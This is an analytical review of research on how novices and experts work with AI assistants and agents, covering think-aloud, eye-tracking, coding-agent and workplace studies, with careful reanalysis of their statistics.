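Think-aloud speech is the best source of evidence about doubt and intention. Without it, nobody would know that the gym novice skipped the good advice because of an unfamiliar word. But samples are usually small because someone has to run every session and analyze hours of speech. Participants also know that a researcher is listening.

People also tend to stop talking, or leave things out, when a task becomes demanding, as Ericsson and Simon noted in 1980. *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students' Think-Aloud Protocols* points out that people also commonly fall silent because they are doing something so familiar that it takes no thought. Silence may therefore reflect overload in a novice but familiarity in an expert. Van den Broek adds that some people are better at putting thoughts into words, which can distort comparisons between strong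 and weak participants.

Reminders only partly solve this. Wurgaft and colleagues used software that checked every 20 seconds whether participants were speaking enough, but they still had to discard 1,240 of 6,400 recordings (19%) that contained nothing relevant to the task.

Asking people afterwards is no substitute for recording them as they work. Ericsson and Simon point out that someone can say "yes" to a question about how they solved a problem without remembering anything about it. By the same reasoning, a novice's claim to have checked the answer is weak evidence that they did. The evidence is stronger if they describe a particular check and the screen recording confirms it.

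Chat transcripts are much easier to collect in large numbers than think-aloud speech, and people can produce them with nobody watching. But a transcript does not show what users read, what they checked elsewhere or what they silently rejected. In the gym example, the chat alone would show a request for code and a question about other causes. A coder reading the transcript could not tell whether the novice had run the code or which of the two later suggestions they had tried.

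Judging users by their prompts can make careful ones look careless. Junus and Brophy (2026), in *Investigating Novice End-User Programmers' Problem-Solving Through Student–GenAI Interaction Patterns*, coded the prompts that first-year engineering students wrote during a programming exercise in autumn 2025. They took a phrase like "I tested…, still fails…" as a sign that a student was steering the assistant, and classed a run of requests like "Ok, now do…", with no mention of checking, as "drifting". But a student who tests each version, finds that it works and asks for the next feature would write much the same prompts as one who tests nothing.

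People may also hold back more in writing. Ericsson and Simon cite a creativity experiment that linked writing to self-censorship and found that written answers differed from spoken ones in number and kind. Someone might mutter that an answer looks odd but not type it.

Transcripts can also be missing or unusable. Students in Junus and Brophy's study submitted links to their chats, and 61 submissions remained after the removal of duplicates and other cleaning. Of these, 16 links did not open and four chats had no usable prompts, which left 41. The study gives no figure for agreement between coders.

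Screen recordings fill some of these gaps, since they show what people paste, edit and run, and which other pages they open. Eye tracking adds where they look and for how long. Prather and colleagues placed a tracker below the screen and overlaid each student's gaze on the recording as red circles, which grew as the student kept looking at one spot. A large circle on a wrong line of code could mean that the student was checking the line or was confused by it, and what the student says can help show which. Van den Broek notes that reading researchers have mostly compared speech and eye movements from different people or different texts, so their conclusions apply only to groups. Prather and colleagues recorded both at once, which allows the two to be compared for one person at one moment.

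### Language models as coders

In the arithmetic study, two researchers took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 attempts by hand. At that pace, all 4,947 usable attempts would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them in under two hours for $74. But all seven models that Wurgaft and colleagues tested agreed with the two researchers less than the researchers agreed with each other.

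Other results are similarly mixed. Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025), in *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, used GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 to code audio transcripts from physics education. After they tuned the prompts, kappa with the human codes was above 0.6 for three themes and moderate for a fourth. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, from October 2026, found that asking a model to reason step by step sometimes reduced its agreement with people if the researchers had not refined the instructions. That study used one model and one set of 60 transcripts.

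Liu and colleagues' study of teachers is the most relevant here because it used chats with an assistant. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each comparison.

| | Teachers' requests | Assistant's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Two people coding separately | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| People and Claude 3.5 Haiku coding separately | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| People reviewing the labels from Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The model did worse than a second person on requests and about as well on replies. But two trained people reached a kappa of only 0.30 on replies, which suggests that the reply categories were unclear, a problem that a better model would not fix.

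Agreement rose sharply when people reviewed the model's labels instead of choosing their own. Many messages could reasonably take more than one label, so the reviewers may have been right to accept the model's choice. But they may also have accepted plausible labels that they would never have chosen, which would be an example of the over-reliance being studied. The kappa values don't show how much each explanation contributed.

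Judging whether advice is correct may be even harder. *Invisible Saboteurs* used GPT-4o, given the task's solutions, to judge which of the two chatbots' replies was more accurate. On 15 questions that contained a misconception, GPT-4o agreed with an outside expert 73% of the time, counting half a point when only one of them called a tie.

Newer models have replaced all of those named here and may well code transcripts more accurately. Researchers can test this by having people label a fresh sample before seeing the model's labels. But the gym novice's chat does not show that the novice skipped the right answer, so even a perfect coder would miss it.

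## Think-aloud studies of novices working with an assistant

The gym program is a simplified version of the income program that Bo and colleagues gave to eight students in their 2025 study at a Canadian university. The students had some machine learning experience but did not consider themselves experts. In an hour-long session, each thought aloud while using ChatGPT to find out why the program performed so badly. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o mini, a small model available to free accounts at the time.

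### Three planted faults

The program used a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. The researchers built three faults into the task.

| Fault | What goes wrong | One possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The trees can become as complex as they like | The model fits quirks of its training data and does badly on new data | Limit the depth of the trees |
| The program splits the data without shuffling it | The training data and the test data differ | Shuffle before splitting |
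| High earners are a minority, and nothing corrects for this | The model does badly on high earners | Give high earners more weight |

Nobody told the students how many faults there were or which score to improve. Each student fixed or tried to fix at least one fault. Four worked on two faults, and two worked on all three.

The researchers then ran each student's final program on held-out data, meaning data kept back for this purpose, and calculated its F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of people the model flags as high earners who really are, with recall, the share of real high earners whom the model flags:

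F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall. It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either one is low. Suppose 100 people out of 1,000 are high earners, and a model flags 50 people, 20 of them correctly. Precision is 20/50 = 0.4, recall is 20/100 = 0.2, and F1 is about 0.27. The model is right about 890 people, so its accuracy is 89%. A model that flags nobody has an accuracy of 90% and an F1 of 0. A novice who looks only at accuracy would prefer the second model, even though it finds no high earners.

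The untouched program scored 0.16, and the researchers' best random forest scored about 0.32. The students' programs scored between 0 and 0.28, so at least one student made the model worse. Students had no way of knowing that 0.28 was close to the limit, and it looks like a failure on a scale that runs to 1.

### Leading and being led

One student, who already had an idea of the cause, led the exchange by asking, "What are the most important hyper parameters for Random Forest?" (Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the depth of the trees.) ChatGPT led another student, who asked, "What is wrong with this code?" and said aloud that they did not know how to start.

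Four of the five highest-scoring students led the assistant in at least half of their turns. Students who were led by the assistant tended to rely on it too much, while those who led it tended not to use advice that would have helped them.

They call the first a leading query, a request that contains a mistaken idea. The student who wanted to standardise the data wrote, "Give me the code for feature standardization." As in the gym example, standardising doesn't help a model built from decision trees, but ChatGPT supplied the code anyway, and the student spent time on a useless step.

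When students asked broad questions, ChatGPT sometimes replied with more than ten possible remedies. The students had too little time and knowledge to pick out the ones that mattered, so they could miss the right answer even when ChatGPT had listed it.

Verification failed even when a student had the right idea and ChatGPT gave reasonable advice. One student spent a long time looking for the best settings for the forest model, but the values ChatGPT suggested did not suit this dataset. Many students were also unsure whether to look at accuracy or F1, or at the training or test score, and had trouble telling ChatGPT what had changed.

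These failures need different kinds of help. An assistant that questions the request could prevent the detour into standardisation, and a shorter, ranked list could make filtering easier. Neither change would help a student decide which score to trust. In the experiment with two chatbots, the same group later tested how an assistant's agreeableness affects novices.

### Whether less skill means less help

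Before the task, the students answered five multiple-choice questions on machine learning. Their quiz results correlated strongly with their final F1 scores (r = 0.93), but their own ratings of their experience did not predict the scores. Bo and colleagues conclude that less skilled users struggle to speed up their work with an assistant, but warn that the sample was small.

With only eight people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.65 to 0.99. Even 0.65 is a strong correlation, so people who knew more probably did get better results in this task. But this would probably be true even if nobody had used ChatGPT, since people who know more about machine learning are better at repairing machine-learning programs.

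In a hypothetical example, a weaker student would score 0.04 alone and 0.14 with ChatGPT, while a stronger student would score 0.26 alone and 0.28 with it. The quiz would still predict who does better, even though the weaker student gained five times as much. The study had no group without the assistant, so its data fit this example as well as one in which the stronger student gains more. It also measured the quality of the final program rather than how fast the students worked, which is what "accelerate" would normally mean.

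The link between leading and high scores has a similar weakness. A student who knows what usually goes wrong with a random forest can both ask precise questions and recognise a good answer. Telling a less knowledgeable student to ask precise questions might only produce more requests like the one for standardisation.

### Acceleration, exploration, shepherding and drifting

Bo and colleagues relate leading and being led to two older pairs of terms. The first is acceleration and exploration, from the Copilot study by Barke and colleagues. Barke's team noticed these two patterns in their notes only after eight sessions, then designed a new task to examine them. In the first half, participants programmed a well-known number sequence, which the researchers expected everyone to find familiar. In the second half, they had to plot the numbers with a library that few of them knew well.

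The same programmer can therefore switch between the two modes, accelerating through the familiar half of a task and exploring in the other. While accelerating, programmers glanced at a suggestion to see whether it had the shape they expected. While exploring, they wrote explicit requests, compared alternatives and checked more thoroughly.

The terms "shepherding" and "drifting" come from *It's Weird that it Knows What I Want*, a study of 19 students on an introductory course who used Copilot for the first time in April 2022. They had 30 minutes to write a program that fills in the numbers on a Minesweeper board. Some typed out Copilot's suggestions character by character instead of accepting them with one key. Thirteen accepted code and then deleted it unchanged, which suggests that they had not read it properly before accepting it.

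Shepherding means spending most of the time trying to get the tool to produce the code the student thinks they need. Drifting means accepting a suggestion, adapting it, deleting it and moving on to the next without a direction. One student who accepted many unhelpful suggestions still said, "It kind of feels like it's generating what I'm thinking." But three students said that Copilot had shown them something new, and several learned from its suggestions about two-dimensional arrays, which the course had not yet covered.

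The three pairs overlap only loosely. Someone who explores doesn't know the next step but may check every suggestion, while someone who is led may check nothing. Shepherding can also differ from leading, because someone who shepherds may write hardly any code, and *The Widening Gap* later describes shepherding as a form of over-reliance. A study that reports more "exploration" among novices therefore doesn't show that they over-rely more.

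### Students who accelerated and students who struggled

In *The Widening Gap*, Prather and colleagues gave their 21 students 35 minutes to write a program that reads numbers until the user enters zero, then reports whether more of them were positive or negative. An automatic checker ran each submission against a set of test cases. The students could use ChatGPT and Copilot, in versions no newer than spring 2024. They had practice with both because their teacher, one of the researchers, had used the tools in class from the start and pointed out mistakes they made.

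Twenty of the 21 students finished. The researchers saw no metacognitive difficulties in 11 students and at least one in each of the other ten. Based on the individual times in the study, the first group averaged 12 minutes and the second 23, counting the student who ran out of time as 35.

The fastest student finished in five minutes. They began by naming variables for the current number and the two counts. Copilot then suggested a suitable loop, which the student checked against the task description and accepted. Another student finished in under seven minutes after accepting only two of Copilot's 20 suggestions. Both already knew roughly what the program should look like and could tell at a glance whether a suggestion fitted. Prather and colleagues connect this with "negative expertise", the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's term for knowing what not to do.

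Students who struggled accepted more suggestions, but the difference was smaller than the study reports. It gives average acceptance rates of 34.1% for students with difficulties and 24.5% for the rest. Those averages are correct only if the one student who failed the task is counted as having no difficulties, but that student had five. With the student in the right group, the averages are about 33% and 25%. Acceptance rate alone is also a poor measure of judgement. Three of the students who accelerated accepted about 30% of suggestions, but the ones they used were exactly what they needed.

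Five of the difficulties were already familiar from a 2018 study of students working without AI. The most common in 2024 was "location", in which students rush past the planning stage and lose track of how far they have got. The researchers added three that arose with the tools:

- **Interruption:** frequent suggestions keep the student from concentrating. One student said of Copilot's suggestions, "I would forget what I was actually thinking about."
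- **Mislead:** the tool sends the student down a wrong path. Copilot offered one student a row of separate variables for the input, and the student concluded that the user would enter exactly four numbers. The resulting program passed one of 25 test cases.
- **Progression:** the student has fallen behind in the course but does not realise it, because the work seems to be going well. One student copied a program from ChatGPT and then asked the researcher, "How does a loop stop?" That student went on to pass every test.

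According to the case descriptions, four students had trouble with interruption, three with progression and two with being misled. The study's summary table swaps the first two labels, so counts taken from it will differ.

A tool can also amplify a student's existing mistake. One student misread the task and began to count odd and even numbers. From that start, Copilot completed most of a program for the wrong problem. The student reread the instructions several times, asked ChatGPT about other possible causes and made several small repairs. When they finally noticed the mistake, they had a correct program within three minutes. Checking the code alone would not have exposed the problem, because the code was reasonable for the program Copilot had been completing.

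### The illusion of competence

Prather and colleagues argue that most of the ten students who struggled finished with an illusion of competence, believing they understood more than they did. They base this on the contrast between what students did and how they described it. The student who asked how a loop stops had said they used ChatGPT "more like a personal tutor than an answer solver". Another said ChatGPT had helped validate their own problem solving, but they had got stuck and then rewritten their program to match its answer.

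The contrast is convincing in those cases, but it doesn't fit every student. One who ended up pasting in ChatGPT's entire program told the researchers, "I really don't understand code at all." The student who spoke of validation had also called themselves a failure during the task. People can know they are weak at programming and still give a flattering account of one session.

The study also did not test understanding afterwards. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) recommends asking students to explain their program aloud, trace what it does or change it some days later. If a student expected to manage this and could not, that would be much stronger evidence of an illusion than a generous description of ChatGPT.

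The comparison with students who had no AI comes from the 2018 study, which used the same problem and time limit. Of its 31 students, 11 did not finish, and all 11 realised they could not solve the problem. If the two groups were alike, the rise from 20 of 31 students finishing to 20 of 21 would be unlikely to come from chance alone (p ≈ 0.02, Fisher's exact test). But the students were in different classes several years apart, and those in 2024 had learned to program with AI from the beginning. The researchers believe most of the ten who struggled would have failed without the tools, which is a plausible judgement based on watching them.

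If it is correct, the tools narrowed the gap in who finished, so the widening in the study's title must concern speed or understanding. Students with lower course grades took longer (r = −0.73) and had more of both the new difficulties (r = −0.50) and the ones students had before these tools existed (r = −0.48). Weaker students had a harder time with the tools, but these results don't show that the tools put them further behind than they would otherwise have been.

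### Novices with coding agents

The students in these studies had code in front of them, whereas a coding agent can take a general request, write all the files and run the program itself. In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025) had 19 students think aloud while they used such an agent, on the platform Replit, to build a budgeting app. "Vibe coding" means building software by prompting, without systematically reading the code. Nine of the students were taking an introductory course and ten an advanced one.

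Both groups spent most of their effort trying out the app. Only about 7% of the recorded actions involved reading or editing code or error logs, partly because Replit does not show the code by default. Students tried unusual input, such as a negative number or an empty field, in only 26 of their 1,164 interactions with the app, and none of them wrote an automated test. Geng and colleagues point out that basic features kept breaking, so some students may never have reached the stage where unusual input was worth trying.

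The groups differed more in how they reported problems. On average, 29% of the introductory students' prompts gave the agent almost no useful information (for example, "it's still not working"), compared with 8% for the advanced students. Seven of the ten advanced students referred to particular pieces of code in their prompts, but only one of the nine introductory students did. An agent can often find a fault from a vague complaint. When it can't, an advanced student can point it to specific code, while an introductory student can only complain again or start over. Four of the 19 students, two from each course, restarted the whole project.

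*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people notice when an agent's finished work is wrong. The researchers recorded 36 participants' screens, actions and eye movements and interviewed them afterwards, but the participants did not think aloud. Each participant used an agent for six short Python tasks. In two of these, the agent's code was wrong but passed the checks on the screen. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

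Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners, so their figure amounts to two defects out of 12. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place.

The researchers traced how far each attempt got, which shows where the checking failed.

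| Stage reached | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Task with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by reading and editing the code directly, for a total of 28. The largest loss came between general and specific checks. In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Running the example again or asking the agent to check its work would probably not have revealed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero, but someone has to suspect a problem with refunds before running that test. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not see what it meant.

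Participants improved with practice. They saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before but recognised more of the defects they came across. The fix rate depended heavily on the specific defects. Participants fixed 75% of them in the billing task but only 8% in another, so the overall rate would change with a different set of tasks. Because the researchers planted the defects, the study does not show how often a current agent would make such mistakes on its own.

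Novices may be better at noticing when an assistant's output doesn't suit their purpose than when it is wrong. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) collected journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students described 962 exchanges with AI tools. The students reported stepping in 172 times. In 74.4% of these cases the output did not fit the task, for example because it was too general or too complicated, and in 16.9% the student saw an error. Judging fit requires knowledge of the project, which the student has and the assistant may lack.

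But the journals can't show how many errors there were. Students described an intervention only when they had judged the output to be flawed, so errors they missed weren't recorded. The course also centred on design and requirements, where fit matters more than in a short programming exercise.

### What eye movements add

Eye tracking can show which part of an answer a student used. In *The Widening Gap*, a student asked ChatGPT what was wrong with their code and received four useful points of explanation, but skipped them and looked straight at the corrected program. Another student was writing the inside of a loop while looking at the part of ChatGPT's program that prints the result.

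Eye tracking can also qualify what people say about distraction. Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026), in *An Eye for AI*, tracked 35 professional and student developers as they worked with automatic code suggestions. The developers never looked at about half of the suggestions, and looked at the others for about 0.9 seconds on average. They used fewer than a quarter of those they looked at. Each glance interrupted their work only briefly. But the students in *The Widening Gap* who complained of interruption often stopped to consider Copilot's suggestions, and some changed their plan as a result. How much a suggestion disrupts work may therefore depend more on whether the reader can dismiss it quickly than on the fact that it appears.

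In *Beyond the Prompt*, Mohamed, Parvin and colleagues (2026) had novice programmers write summaries of code. With AI help, the novices divided their attention differently among parts such as loops and method calls and wrote longer summaries, but the quality of the summaries did not change significantly, whether people or software judged it. The less experienced novices tended to ask the assistant for a summary outright, while others asked it to clarify the code or evaluate a summary they had written.

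*Looks Fine to Me* suggests that over-reliance will be difficult to detect from people's gaze. Across all participants, those who fixed a silent defect moved their eyes less often than those who did not. Yet the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other made more fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per minute in the task where they succeeded, so the first comparison partly reflected differences between people. Time was a better guide, with participants spending an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they did not, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

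### From single cases to the effect of help

One well-recorded case is enough to show that a failure can happen. The student who built a program for exactly four numbers had not planned to do so before Copilot's suggestion appeared, and the recording shows the student adopting the idea. Designers can learn from that case even if it is rare. Better models should make such bad suggestions less common, but they could also make it easier to finish a program without understanding it, as the student who asked about loops did.

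It is much less certain how common each failure is. Two of the 21 students (10%) were misled, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 30%. This interval assumes a random sample, but the students were volunteers from one class whose teacher ran the study. The rate in a larger class with a different problem or a newer assistant could fall outside this range.

Watching students also can't show whether an assistant helps on balance, because nobody can watch the same student do a task for the first time both with and without it. The student who counted odd and even numbers might have noticed the mistake sooner without Copilot's code to repair, or might have spent the whole 35 minutes on it. To find out which is more common, researchers need to randomly assign similar people to work with or without the assistant and compare what they finish.

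## Workplace and technical trials that compare novices with experts

The strongest evidence that novices gain most from an assistant comes from customer support, which suits comparisons of novices with experts because firms already record each worker's speed and customers' satisfaction. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who handled support chats for a large business-software firm.

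### Customer support

The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. It ran on an OpenAI GPT model that dates from early 2023 at the latest, since the first draft of the study is from that April. The firm introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it.

Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30%. Agents with two months of experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months of experience and no assistant. The most experienced and most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

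Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant passes on the habits of the best agents. Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. During outages, when the software gave no suggestions, agents were still more productive than before they first had it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. The gains were largest on moderately rare problems, where agents had little practice but the assistant still had enough training examples.

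Issues resolved per hour is a fairly demanding measure, because a quick but useless reply doesn't count. The agents could also check much of the advice as they worked, since a customer can report within minutes that a fix has failed. But these novices were new employees doing the job the firm had hired them for, not people attempting work in an unfamiliar field.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a similar assistant, run in early 2024 at the online retailer Alibaba using the company's Qwen models. The 5,940 agents had all been in the job for less than a year. They handled refunds, exchanges and late deliveries, often in several chats at once. About half of them received the assistant for four weeks.

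The assistant shortened the average chat by 1.1%, or about five seconds, and raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It did not clearly change how often customers came back with the same issue within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. The researchers also divided the agents into fifths by their pre-trial ratings.

| Agents by earlier rating | Effect on rating (points) | Effect on repeat contacts |
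|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 | No clear change |
| Second fifth | +0.19 | No clear change |
| Middle fifth | +0.08 | No clear change |
| Fourth fifth | No clear change | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 | +0.9 percentage points |

Customers of the weakest agents were much happier but just as likely to return with the same problem, which a study that measured only speed and ratings would have missed. Ni and colleagues point out that the company's rules on what agents could offer had not changed. An agent might explain a refused refund faster and more politely, for example, but still could not approve it.

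The best agents used the assistant in 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the weakest, so the researchers doubt that heavy reliance explains the decline. They think the assistant disrupted the way the best agents moved between chats. When these agents used it, they took longer to reply in the later stages of a chat, and more customers came back within ten minutes. The best agents were fairly new to the job, so the result may not apply to agents with years of experience.

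Both the weakest and the best agents were only slightly more likely to use a suggestion when it matched the type of issue they later recorded. The weakest used 40% of matching suggestions and 37% of the others, while the best used 20% and 16%. These small differences suggest that neither group was good at setting aside unsuitable suggestions, although the recorded issue is an imperfect measure of suitability because a suggestion may influence what the agent records.

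The estimates for each fifth may be too large. Some agents fall into the lowest fifth after an unlucky month, and their ratings would recover without help, so the weakest agents in the comparison group should also have improved. But ratings for the weakest agents with the assistant rose by 0.80 points, almost the same as the estimated effect of 0.81. That would mean the weakest agents without it hardly improved, which is surprising.

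### Reverse engineering

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its original code. Names and comments are usually missing, so an analyst has to infer the purpose of each part. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented in February 2026, Basque, Doria and colleagues recorded 109 hours of this work by 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts. The novices averaged about two years of experience and the experts six, so these novices knew much more than complete beginners.

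In sessions held in 2024 and 2025, each participant studied two programs and had to explain how someone could obtain a secret text that each program protected. Participants had an assistant for one of the two programs, chosen at random, and could choose among models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They could read the programs but not run them, so they could not directly test their explanations.

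Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8. Dividing the score by the time taken gave a rate of understanding in points per minute. The novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 with the assistant, an increase of about 98% before rounding. Their rate with the assistant was not statistically different from the experts' rate, which was about 0.08 and barely changed with the assistant.

The rate combines speed and quality, so it can't show which of them improved. A novice who earns three points in 75 minutes has a rate of 0.04. The same novice could reach 0.07 by earning three points in 43 minutes or more than five in 75. Participants also chose when to stop. Someone who stopped after 20 minutes with two points would have a rate of 0.10, above the expert average, despite understanding little of the program.

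In the study, novices averaged 3.12 points and experts 4.79. Basque and colleagues describe these as scores without the assistant, but they match the averages for all the explanations, with and without it. They therefore show that experts understood more overall, but not whether the assistant helped novices understand more.

The novices also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Five of the ten participants with the highest rates while using the assistant were novices, as were nine of the ten with the lowest rates. Both groups sent similar numbers of requests in total, but the high scorers asked about a part of the program 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.4 times for the low scorers. Most of the high scorers asked about a part only when they first opened it. This doesn't necessarily mean that asking less would help, since people who are stuck have more reason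 to ask again.

The assistant did best on standard parts of the programs. It gave suitable names to 85% of the functions that implemented well-known algorithms, compared with 66% for people. For the other functions, the rates were 57% for the assistant and 65% for people, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts with the assistant spent much less time on four standard functions but more time on two custom ones, which helps explain why their overall rate hardly changed.

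False suggestions did most harm when participants asked the assistant to look for security flaws. Three people reported a nonexistent buffer overflow, a flaw in which data spills into neighbouring memory. The assistant had suggested it each time, and they spent more than twice the average time on the functions concerned. Invented flaws like this appeared only in explanations written with the assistant. But ten explanations written with it and ten written without it contained misunderstandings of some kind, so the assistant did not make mistakes more common overall.

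People who named more functions and variables themselves tended to understand the program better, but names supplied by the assistant were not linked to better understanding. Choosing a name may force people to decide what the code does, or people who already understand the code may find it easier to name. One expert worried that novices with an assistant would work through many programs "without actually understanding what's going on".

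### Planning an article and writing it

Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested whether AI lets people do another profession's work. Their 78 participants worked at IG, a British online trading company. Twelve were web analysts who regularly wrote articles for its website. Another 26 were marketing specialists who knew the subject but did not write such articles, and 40 were software developers, data scientists and other technology specialists with no marketing background.

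In an experiment designed in 2024, participants planned an article about investing and then wrote it. The researchers randomly gave some of them IG's own generative AI tools. *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) and *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) report these average scores on a five-point scale.

| | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article without AI | Article with AI |
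|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | Not given | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | Not given | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 | 3.42 |

With AI, both groups of outsiders planned articles about as well as the web analysts. In writing the articles, the marketing specialists came close to the analysts, but the technology specialists scored about half a point lower and hardly better than their colleagues without AI. Harvard Business Review gives the technology specialists' two writing scores in the opposite order, but Rand also reports 3.42 as the score with AI, and the difference is negligible either way.

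Neither account gives the other two groups' writing scores without AI, so it is unclear how much AI helped the marketing specialists, though they clearly wrote good articles with it.

Across all participants, AI also cut planning time from 63 minutes to 23 and writing time from 87 minutes to 22. If the technology specialists saved a similar share of their time, AI let them write articles of the same quality in about a quarter of the time, though it did not bring them closer to the specialists' standard.

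Candelon and Bojinov (2026), the latter one of the researchers, explain what went wrong in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*. The technology specialists treated the articles like technical documents, and often made the AI's text worse by shortening it or removing sales language and prompts for readers to act. A data scientist who didn't understand the AI's suggestions admitted, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

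Participants who cut useful text from the AI were relying on it too little, so telling them to be more sceptical of AI could have made their articles worse. But according to Harvard Business Review, many technology specialists simply pasted in what the AI wrote. Scoring the AI's unedited articles would show whether the specialists' changes did more harm than good.

The experiment is too small to show that any two groups were equally good. If half of each group had AI, the comparison would be between six web analysts and 13 marketing specialists. If individual scores also typically varied by about half a point around the average, the margin of error would be about half a point either way, which is as large as the gap between the technology specialists and the rest.

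### Business advice in Kenya

In a five-month trial in Kenya, weaker entrepreneurs did worse when they had access to an AI business adviser. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly chose which of 640 entrepreneurs could use the adviser, which ran on GPT-4. They measured revenue and profit, so faster work and well-written plans counted only if they affected the business.

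The researchers found no clear average effect. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, businesses that were doing poorly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those doing well may have improved by more than 15%. The evidence that the effects differed is stronger than the evidence for the size of either effect, because each estimate uses only part of the sample.

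Such a split is easy to miss in an average. If a weak business's earnings fall from 100 to 90 and a strong one's rise from 200 to 230, their average earnings rise by almost 7%, while the gap between them widens from 100 to 140.

The difference seems to have come from which advice the owners acted on. If the adviser suggests that a shop cut its prices, advertise more or stock different goods, an owner who understands the business well might see that profit margins are too thin for a price cut. Another might choose the price cut because it is easiest to try, and lose money on every sale.

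A low-performing entrepreneur is not necessarily a novice. Some may have had years of experience but a poor location or little money to invest. Those constraints could also limit which advice they were able to follow. The advice was difficult to check because its effects might take weeks to appear, and by then the season, a new competitor or a change in costs could also have affected sales.

### A task chosen to defeat GPT-4

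Skilled people can also do worse with an assistant. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Boston Consulting Group gave some of its consultants access to GPT-4. All 758 participants were professionals working in their own field. The researchers use "jagged frontier" to mean that tasks that seem equally hard to people may be easy or very difficult for a model.

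About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks that the researchers knew GPT-4 handled well, such as proposing a new shoe and planning its launch. Those with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster than those without it. Graders gave the consultants without GPT-4 an average of 4.4 out of 10, and those with it 5.7 or 5.9, depending on whether they had also received advice on writing prompts.

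Consultants who had scored in the lower half on an earlier task improved more than those in the upper half. But this comparison includes only people who had GPT-4. As at Alibaba, some of the lower half had done unusually badly on the earlier task and would have improved anyway, so the comparison probably overstates how much GPT-4 narrowed the gap.

The other consultants analysed a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed, but interviews with company staff included details that changed the answer. *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that 84.5% of consultants without GPT-4 answered correctly, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it.

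The average for those two groups is about 65%, which is 19 percentage points lower than the 84.5% for consultants without GPT-4. The article's abstract describes this as "19% less likely", but the relative fall is closer to 23%. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* correctly gives the difference in percentage points.

This is good evidence that expertise does not fully protect people from a plausible wrong answer, even when they have the information needed to correct it. But the researchers chose the task because GPT-4 failed at it, so the result doesn't show how often consultants would meet such a problem at work. Models are now much stronger than the version they tested, and a current one might well solve this case.

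### When an agent does the work

In all these experiments, people decided what to do with the assistant's suggestions. An agent that does the work itself could help novices more, because it can carry out steps they don't know how to do. It would also give them fewer chances to spoil good work, as the technology specialists did with their articles.

An assistant's work still needs checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed far fewer of a coding agent's silent defects than advanced programmers did, so even when an agent writes the same code for both, the quality of what they hand in can differ widely. Everyone in that study used the agent, so it can't show who gained more from it. Someone who could not have written the program at all may gain a great deal from a version with one defect, provided the defect does little harm.

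A randomised trial with both novices and experts could show whether agents change the pattern. It would need to test the finished work for faults not visible on the screen, since almost anyone can get an agent to produce something that runs.

### Which features of a task matter

Some of these results support the view that assistants narrow the gap between novices and experts, and others the view that they widen it.

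| Task | How people could check the advice | Less skilled people | More skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software support | Customer's reply | Large gain | Slightly faster, slightly lower quality |
| Alibaba support | Customer's reply, but not whether they would return | Higher ratings, no fewer repeat contacts | Lower ratings, more repeat contacts |
| Reverse engineering | Reading the program | Large gain in points per minute | No clear change |
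| Planning an article | Comparing it with a usual structure | Large gain | Smaller gain |
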